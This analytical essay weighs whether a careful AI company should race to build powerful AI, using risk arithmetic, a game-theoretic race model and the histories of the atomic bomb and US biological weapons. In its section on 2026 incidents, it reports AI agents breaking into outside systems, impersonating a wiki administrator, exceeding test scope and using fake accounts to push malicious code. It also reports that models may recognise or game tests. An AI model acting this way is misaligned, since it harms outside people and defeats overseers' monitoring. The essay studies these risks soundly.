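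Timing matters because extra time could be used for safety research. Amodei believes that another year or two of research on present-day models could greatly reduce the risk. If, to use invented figures, two years of such work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, each month would cut it by about 0.4 percentage points on average. A company that brought the decisive system forward by five months would then add about two points to the risk. The more a developer expects safety research to help, the more reason it has to avoid shortening the time available for it.

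Whether others would build it just as dangerously is a further question. If a careful company withdrew, its customers, investors and staff might go to a company with weak safeguards, or its researchers might improve the safeguards of the company that hired them. Other developers differ in how careful they are, and their level of care can change. The "better us than them" argument is much stronger against a developer that does no safety testing than against one that does nearly as much as Anthropic.

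### When every company believes it

Suppose two companies would each rather wait if the other did too. Each believes the other will keep building, so both keep building, and each can then point to the other as proof that it was right. Arbel and Tokson make this argument about the United States and China, using the word "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests in response, and both treat the new spending as further evidence of a race. They add that companies can use the race as an excuse for neglecting safety.

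The founding of OpenAI as a rival to Google, and then of Anthropic as a rival to OpenAI, fits this pattern fairly well. Each new company made the replacement claim truer for the next one to consider it. (Weapons scientists in wartime have also raced against rivals who turned out to be much further behind than they feared.)

The belief that others will build powerful AI anyway can be true even if companies make it true by acting on it. A company deciding today has real rivals, and they would not stop because it did. But if every company that accepts this argument withdrew, the chance that somebody builds powerful AI could be a good deal lower than if only one did. Each company can therefore be right about its own situation even though together they create the situation they regret.

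If the companies would all prefer to wait together, a reliable way of checking on one another might be enough to get them out of the race. It would not be enough if each would rather race even when the others wait. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, but Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a run of incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. So companies do sometimes slow down without waiting for everyone else to agree.

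Whether the race can be changed also affects what a company owes others if it joins. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure what is right for a developer that can't stop the race but thinks it can race more safely than its competitors. He is confident, however, that anyone who takes on building superintelligence also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". The claim that others would build it anyway is a weaker excuse for a company that isn't trying hard to change that.

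### What one more builder adds and removes

Suppose for the moment that the replacement claim is certainly true, so that somebody will build the decisive system whatever the careful company does. Let *t* be the risk of catastrophe if a rival builds it and *u* the risk if the careful company does. The safety advantage is then *t − u*. Let *q* be the chance that, by entering, the careful company becomes the one that builds it. Entering also has two effects that don't depend on who finishes first. It makes the race faster, which adds a risk *a*, and it gives rivals safety practices to copy, which removes a risk *s*. (The letter *s* stood for the safety advantage in the earlier arithmetic, which left copying out.)

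If the company stays out, the risk is *t*. If it enters, there is a chance *q* of facing the risk *u* and a chance *1 − q* of facing *t*, which averages out at *t − q(t − u)*. After adding *a* and taking away *s*, the change in risk from entering is

*a − s − q(t − u)*

Entering makes the world safer only if the danger from the extra hurry is smaller than the combined benefits from copying and from perhaps winning.

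In an example with invented figures, a rival's system carries a 20% risk, the careful company's carries a 15% risk, and the company has a 30% chance of being the one that builds it. That chance lowers the risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points, and copying removes another half point, for a total reduction of 2 points. Entering therefore lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19% if the faster race adds 1 point, but raises it to 21% if the faster race adds 3.

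Now suppose the company has misjudged itself and the true risk from its own system is 18%. Its chance of winning then lowers the risk by only 0.6 points, and the total benefit falls to 1.1 points. If added hurry raises the risk by 1 point, entering still lowers the overall risk, but only by 0.1 points. If hurry adds 3 points, entering raises the overall risk by 1.9 points. In the favourable case, a three-point error about the company's own safety removes nine-tenths of the gain. Today's methods could hardly detect an error of that size, and a company has every reason to think well of its own work.

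As in the earlier arithmetic, doubt about whether someone else would build the system matters. Even in the favourable case, a 5% chance that nobody else would have built it cancels the whole gain, because the world avoids all of *t* if nobody builds the system, but only the difference in risk between the two developers if the careful company wins.

Amodei rejects the view of AI as a roll of cosmic dice, and might object that the formula treats it as one. He is right that these numbers depend on what people do. Better training lowers *u*, and a safeguard that everyone adopts lowers *t*. He adds that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, which would be another benefit of having a careful company at the frontier. But *a* also depends on people's choices. If people can change the size of the risk, they can also change the speed of the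 race, at least a little, and a company should treat its own contribution to that speed as a choice. Amodei partly accepts this, since he now wants the industry to slow down, though he still calls a pause infeasible.

### A model of the race

The formula takes each developer's level of care as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which competition determines how careful developers are. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper when a race to build powerful AI was still mostly hypothetical.

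In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability matters more than skimping on safety when *μ* is large, but a team can get far ahead by skimping when *μ* is small.

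A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e = 0* a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e = 1* it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts.

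In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability *1/n*. The two effects balance when the safety level is *μ/(en)*, or at total safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both lower safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

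Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Setting *μ* at 2 gives the following risks.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

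Nobody knows what *μ* or *e* is for AI, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the direction in which they change is more informative. Adding a third team raises the risk in every column, and halving the enmity makes it much lower. Giving the teams more information also raises the risk, which the paper calls surprising. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners.

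Extra teams can lower the risk, though, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a crowded field. When *μ* and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than only their own. Still, Armstrong and colleagues think that fewer teams would be safer in most situations, and that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number.

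The model should make a careful company uncomfortable, because every team in it has the same preferences and a team's caution comes from its position in the race. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A well-meaning leader with a small lead therefore behaves much like any other leader with a small lead. Defenders of Anthropic will say that the model leaves out what makes their company different, and real companies do vary in how much they will sacrifice for safety. But the model explains why competition might make a new entrant less careful than it intended to be.

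In this model, enmity is how much a team would dislike a rival's *successful* AI. A developer that fears only a rival's carelessness has no enmity, because it would be content to see the rival succeed safely. Fearing that an authoritarian state would win, or that Hassabis or Musk would become a dictator, counts as enmity. In the model, AI companies make the race more dangerous when they move from "they would be careless" to "they must not have it", even if the fear is reasonable.

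### If there is no decisive system

Both calculations assume that one system decides the outcome, and there may never be such a system. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody won the race for electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, and that every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, but when the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies just had slightly worse planes. The post argues that AI resembles the bomber unless it reaches a threshold at which it suddenly improves itself so much that no one can catch up.

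The post says that in that extreme case, developers could not correct the system at one level before it jumped to a far higher one, so they would probably lose control of it. Being first would then matter enormously, but being careful would help much less, because *u* would be close to *t*. A careful company's best hope would be to have worked out methods beforehand that still worked after the jump. Astral Codex Ten allows for this, saying that if anyone discovered how to align such systems, we would want them to win.

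If there is no decisive system, several companies would run powerful systems side by side, and any of them might fail. Suppose three rivals each carry an independent 5% risk of catastrophe (again an invented figure). The risk that at least one fails is about 14%. A fourth company with only a 3% risk would raise it to about 17%, even though it is the safest of the four. Its entry would help only if it took business from a more dangerous company, improved the others' practices or supplied defences against their failures. Amodei's case for the race to the top relies on such effects, so it fits this scenario better than the case for winning does.

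### How safe is the careful company?

The best outside evidence on *u* comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One of its claims was that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier Claude models. It listed as limitations that relevant traits might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed. Either would weaken the inference from earlier models to later ones.

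In October, three METR researchers examined that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

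This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting this kind of criticism appear. The finding still counts against the "better us than them" argument, because *u* is the risk from the decisive system, which will by definition be very capable. If today's models are safe chiefly because they are weak, that protection will be gone by the time the decisive system is built.

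METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research, in which AI speeds up its own development. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise it. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

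Over those months, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that its classifiers, the automatic filters that should catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Its best tests of automated research revealed little because they had become too easy for the models.

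Some people inside the company have been blunter. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). It speaks well of Anthropic that a senior employee could say this in public, but an admission from someone in his position is hard to dismiss as evidence about *u*.

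### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

The obvious evidence for a comparison with rivals is the series of incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In another case, they took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, recounts that the agents also posed as one of the wiki's administrators, using a username in which a Cyrillic letter replaced a nearly identical Latin one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

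Anthropic has had incidents too. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

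The set-up error makes these four cases easier to excuse, since a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is carrying out its assigned task. An episode at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is harder to excuse. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then its usual practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. In all five cases, the models ran without the safeguards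 against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its general releases, so ordinary customers would have used a more restricted model.

XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this reflects improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. This matters for the safety advantage because *u* has fallen if the training improved, but if the models have only become better at recognising tests, *u* is unchanged and harder for Anthropic to measure.

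Incident counts are a poor way to compare the two companies, because Anthropic searched a very large number of transcripts and a company that searches harder will find more. The companies differ most clearly in disclosure. Anthropic published detailed accounts of its failures, while OpenAI apparently kept quiet about the wiki. However, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the set-up error and playing down the possibility of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the complaint and reports that Amodei agreed the matter could have gone better.

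Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, grants that its models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than those of its main rival, OpenAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe concern that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. So *t − u* is probably positive when the rival is OpenAI, but its size is hard to measure. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, with no settled way to measure whether powerful systems would try to escape human control, and says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the usual tests of alignment. Outsiders, and perhaps Anthropic itself, would struggle to tell an advantage of five points from one of half a point.

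The size of the safety advantage also depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within the range its approaches can solve, and that things look grim for everyone if they go well beyond that. Care makes little difference if alignment is so easy that most developers will manage it, or so hard that nobody will. The advantage is large only if alignment is hard enough that careless companies fail but easy enough for a careful one to solve in time.

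### Do rivals copy what is safe?

Copying is the most promising term in the formula because it doesn't require the careful company to win. CA23 accepts that some of Anthropic's competitors probably have better safety practices than they would have had without it. This is stronger evidence than the same claim from Amodei because it comes from a critic.

A recent possible example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them without waiting for others and had begun working with some by November. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This fits the race to the top, but the agent incidents had alarmed many people that summer, and the White House might have favoured outside checks without Anthropic's example. Companies also may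 not adopt what the accord recommends, and those that do may not become much safer.

Rivals can also copy bad practices. Calvin complains, in the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. If a leader's good example leads rivals to improve, as he believes, then its exceptions should make it easier for them to relax their own standards, and *s* is the net effect of the two. For Anthropic, *s* is probably still positive, though smaller than a list of its good examples would suggest.

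Sharing evidence about risk can also increase risk. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. The race model partly supports this reason, because teams in it take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so secrecy may keep *a* down. But secrecy also makes *u* harder for outsiders to check, because the public has to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

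### What a short lead is worth

CA23 argues that Anthropic's real strategy, whatever the company says, is to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there and use its lead to do alignment research. It would then build superintelligence and gamble on some decisive act to make the world safe. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to finish first. But any plan to pause for safety work near the end requires a lead, and a one-month lead would be very short compared with the year or two of research that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

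A short lead therefore supports one premise of the "better us than them" argument and weakens another. If rivals are a month behind, they would build the system anyway. But a company that wins by a month has hardly any time to take precautions that a careless winner would skip, so *u* rises towards *t*. A two-year lead would give it that time, but would also make it much less plausible that somebody else was about to build the same thing.

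We have the least direct evidence about the remaining quantity, *a*. Calvin's list includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing the company's own chips and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei replies that these are ordinary business and predate his call for pacing. They are ordinary for a frontier company, but *a* measures what happens when one more company does ordinary frontier business, so the reply doesn't make *a* any smaller.

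A better defence is that the field was already crowded. In the race model with *μ* at 2, enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, going from two teams to three raises the risk of disaster by 11 percentage points, while going from five to six raises it by fewer than 5. So Anthropic's arrival in 2021 may have sped up the race more than its departure now would slow it. This supports staying in the race more than it supports having entered it. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is just one more team, but a leading company shows the others what is possible.

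A careful company still needs a reason to be at the front. Calvin complains that after the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". In the original example, a company that stayed too far back to win would give up 1.5 points of benefit, or 0.6 if its own system was more dangerous than it believed. It would keep whatever influence its example still had, and it would add less to the hurry. Leading is the better choice only if the extra hurry does less harm than the chance of winning and the extra influence do good. Amodei says he has learned repeatedly that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" from the frontier. If he is right, the extra influence could be large, but neither he nor his critics have quantified the extra hurry.

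## How the same reasoning turned out with nuclear and biological weapons

Nobody can yet check the replacement claim about AI, because the race is still going on, but two twentieth-century races ended long enough ago to check. The scientists who began work on the atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one whatever they did, but Germany never came close. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly continued and expanded its own program.

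### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Within months, physicists in several countries realised that each split atom might release neutrons that split others, and that this chain reaction might power a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed.

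The full text of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein called powerful bombs conceivable but "much less certain" than the chain reaction. He suggested that Roosevelt choose somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, secure uranium and find money for experiments. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American work on uranium.

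In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of the rare isotope uranium-235. An earlier published estimate was in tons. They told the British government in a memorandum, quoted by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), that no shelter would be effective against a German bomb and that the best reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Frisch later explained that he had kept pursuing the idea because "very probably some German scientists had had the same idea".

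Frisch was making the replacement claim, but he and Peierls did not add Anthropic's argument that their own side would build the technology more safely. They wanted the bomb as a deterrent, and a deterrent works as long as it exists, so coming a close second to Germany would have served their purpose.

A badly run committee oversaw the American programme for its first three years and spent only about $15 million. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, which spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years. By the end of 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industry around it. The Americans therefore began their large-scale effort at about the time Germany gave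 up on building a bomb, and they didn't learn this for two years.

### Was it reasonable to start?

Ord thinks it was, and given what people knew at the time, he is probably right. The German war office had started a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939. Germany also had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942, German physicists got a reactor experiment to produce surplus neutrons, three months before the Americans did.

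Einstein came to regret the letter. Had he known that the Germans would fail, he said, "I would have never lifted a finger". But nobody knew that in 1939, and people can be wrong without being overconfident. Suppose, using invented figures, that a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a loss of 100, that bringing nuclear weapons into the world was a loss of 10, and that an Allied bomb would have fully cancelled the German one. Building was then worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. A physicist in 1940 who put that chance at 30% would have been right to start, even while thinking that Germany would probably fail.

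The Allies did a poor job of checking Germany's progress. Fear of Germany was a main motive for both the British and the American programmes, yet Ord finds that they did surprisingly little spying on the German one. The museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) attributes this partly to secrecy. The Manhattan Project's leaders could tell military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, so intelligence officers could not judge how far Germany had got. Without evidence to the contrary, scientists assumed that Germany's best physicists had the full capacity of German industry behind them, and many believed that Germany was two years ahead.

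The refugees among them had some evidence against this in their own careers. About half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 had emigrated, and Ord thinks a shortage of exceptional scientists was the main thing that might have kept Germany from a bomb. Signs of American work also sped up the German programme slightly, a harm of racing that people could have predicted.

### What the Alsos mission found

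In late 1943 the United States set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German atomic research. Two Italian physicists told them a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris the following summer, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress, although many on the American side did not entirely trust him.

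The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944 and seized the papers of German scientists at the university there. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014) quotes his remark that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

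Groves wanted more evidence. In April 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, and he wrote only then that a German bomb in that war seemed to be ruled out. The alarm had started with just an export ban and a family connection, yet a trove of captured documents had not ended it. Requiring near-certainty before stopping can keep a project running long after the reason for it has probably gone. There is a wartime defence for demanding more evidence to stop than to start, since giving up a real race could have done far more harm than running a needless one. But on the invented figures above, building stops being worthwhile once the chance of a German bomb falls below 10%, and after Strasbourg it must have been well below that.

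By then Alsos, which the Americans had created to find out how far Germany had got towards a bomb, was also helping them get ahead of the Soviet Union. When it entered Germany in February 1945, its orders included keeping German scientists and materials out of Soviet hands.

### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came from Britain to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He described his departure in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, and the museum reprints a long extract from it as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he had believed that his work was meant to prevent a Nazi victory. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had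 abandoned its own bomb project, he asked to leave.

Rotblat's reason for staying had been weakening for some time. He thought that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans would not be first. In remarks quoted in the profile *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalled that he could see this from the beginning but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. So even Rotblat, who became famous for leaving, kept working for months after he began to doubt that he should be there.

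The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they did not hear the argument for leaving from the one person who had acted on it.

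Rotblat asked why the other scientists had not left too. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people at least had a social conscience, but that they were a minority and most scientists were content to let others decide. He was writing forty years later, as someone who had left, and his account may be hard on those who stayed. He was also hard on himself, and wrote that he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if it happened again.

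Curiosity and careers explain why people wanted to go on, but they don't justify the bomb. Avoiding an invasion of Japan is a more serious reason. Many estimates of the deaths in an invasion were far higher than the number the bombs would kill, though Ord replies that an invasion was necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. But this was also a new reason, and a scientist who accepted building a bomb to deter an enemy who might have one might well have rejected dropping it on an enemy who had none. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes the change from a deterrent to a first-strike weapon as gradual. When a purpose changes gradually, people may never notice a point at which they ought to decide again.

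### Trying to steer from inside

Someone who stays on a project can argue that insiders have influence, as AI companies do about the frontier. Several atomic scientists tried to use their influence. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt that telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it might avert an arms race, but Churchill rejected the idea. Ord points out that the plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already sending home the details.

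In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. The committee expected readers to find it odd that the scientists who had started the project were reluctant to use the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) explained that their "compelling reason" for working so fast had been fear that Germany would build the bomb and use it without scruple. It also rejected the argument that taxpayers deserved a return on their money. The country had large stocks of poison gas that it did not use, the report argued, so the public could understand keeping a weapon for extreme emergencies. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island.

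Franck's committee argued that if international control failed and an arms race was inevitable, the leader had every reason to delay its start for as long as possible. Other countries would then join only reluctantly, without knowing for certain that the bomb worked. The committee expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. AI companies also believe a race is coming, but they usually conclude that they must race now, and their product launches show everyone else what works, as OpenAI's release of o1 did. However, the committee's advice suits only a leader who can keep a secret, and it called for holding back the bomb's debut while continuing to develop it.

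Szilard went further in July, though he too objected only to the bomb's use, not its existence. Szilard (1945) wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that the signatories had until recently feared an atomic attack on America. With Germany's defeat "this danger is averted", and the American lead carried an "obligation of restraint". He and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the detailed terms of peace and refused them. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that month, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Byrnes had already told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls that a terrible reason, and reports that Groves later fired many of the signatories.

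These attempts came late, when the government depended less on the scientists' goodwill. Ord credits the scientists with foresight and some notable successes, but does not think their overall effect was obviously good. Insiders hear things early and can get a letter to a president, but in this case that did not give them control over what they had built.

### How a good reason ran out

The Manhattan Project shows how people can become rash, in Aristotle's sense, without becoming more confident. In 1940, confidence that Germany might well build the bomb roughly matched the evidence. By the end of 1944 that evidence had collapsed, so anyone who continued the work because of the German threat, as confident in it as before, had become overconfident.

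Many of the scientists had no way of knowing. Goudsmit had his documents in November 1944, but Franck's committee wrote in June 1945 that its members had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war. The officials who had the news that would have undermined the scientists' reason for working had their own reasons to continue. This makes the scientists less blameworthy, but it doesn't make the project better justified. Someone who takes part in a dangerous project on a condition needs to know who is checking that the condition still holds, and whether that person would tell them if it didn't.

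Continuing the Manhattan Project might still have been right for a different reason. Soviet physicists understood the basic facts by 1940, and somebody would very likely have built a bomb within a decade or two. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* suggests that without the project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably to several countries at once, which might have been better or worse. "Better us than Stalin" was therefore a stronger argument in 1944 than "better us than Hitler". But the American project also added to the Soviet threat. Historians often estimate that spying on it brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

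Anyone who believed that argument in December 1944 could have made it openly and let people like Rotblat decide whether to work for that reason. The lesson for an AI company is to be suspicious when one rival drops out and another is named in its place, while the work continues unchanged. This hasn't quite happened in AI. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and Amodei now worries about authoritarian states, but Google is still in the race.

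### A country that refused

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, such as immunisation. He said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The decision followed a review of whether the old reasons for the programmes still held. His written statement, *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), says that he ordered the review soon after taking office. It was the first in over 15 years, and without one the programmes had lacked definition and direction.

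The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty, but later negotiated the final text of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention with the Americans, and countries signed it in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was at the time beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, which lasted at least into the 1990s and became by far the largest ever. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the expansion as essentially the opposite of Nixon's decision and says new biotechnology drove it.

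The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons but kept making them after the United States had stopped, which seems to support the replacement claim. But Soviet leaders had a replacement claim too. A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that American intelligence spread false stories after 1969 which convinced them that the United States was still making such weapons in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Soviet officials appear to have at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because of that false belief. The belief can't be the whole explanation, since the Soviet programme had begun in the 1920s. The convention also had no inspection system that could have established whether the Americans had stopped.

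Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons looks right even though the Soviets kept making them. The "better us than them" argument works only if the careful party's product replaces the careless party's. American anthrax would have added to the world's stock, and to the number of places anthrax could escape from, without removing any of the Soviet supply. The United States hardly needed anthrax as a deterrent because it already had nuclear weapons. Nixon also kept the defensive research, which could protect people from another country's germs. Giving up the weapons did carry a risk, and luck may be part of why the Soviet Union never attacked America with its own.

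The biological case shows that "they will do it anyway" can be true and still not be a reason to join in. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether a careful company's models displace a careless company's or help defend against them. American anthrax could not displace another country's weapons or help defend against them, and if the careful company's models can't do either, the case for refusing to build them is much the same as in 1969. Anthropic would add that it can't do as Nixon did and keep only the defensive research, because it thinks safety research needs frontier models.

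### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Some of the differences strengthen the companies' argument. In 1944 the Allies were racing a German nuclear programme that barely existed, whereas AI companies can see and use their rivals' products. Nixon could also end the entire US biological weapons programme with one decision, but no single AI company can end a whole country's AI development.

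Other differences count against the AI companies. Frisch and Peierls wrote during a war with Germany, when a mistake could have meant defeat. A company choosing its pace in peacetime has more time to check its assumptions and less excuse for assuming the worst. The atomic scientists also worked under state direction. The official who passed on Roosevelt's orders told them not even to discuss policy, and when Rotblat left, the project went on without him. The head of an AI company can slow the work as well as leave. The scientists at Los Alamos also had no equity in their project. Curiosity, careers and money already spent were enough to keep it moving, and AI companies have all of these plus investors who expect a return.

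The most important difference is the kind of danger. An atomic bomb does its damage when somebody decides to drop it, so it matters a great deal who owns it, and two owners can deter each other. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can do damage without anyone deciding to use it, and a rival's system does nothing to deter it. Nixon's worry about uncontrollable consequences comes closer to this danger than anything in the Einstein letter.

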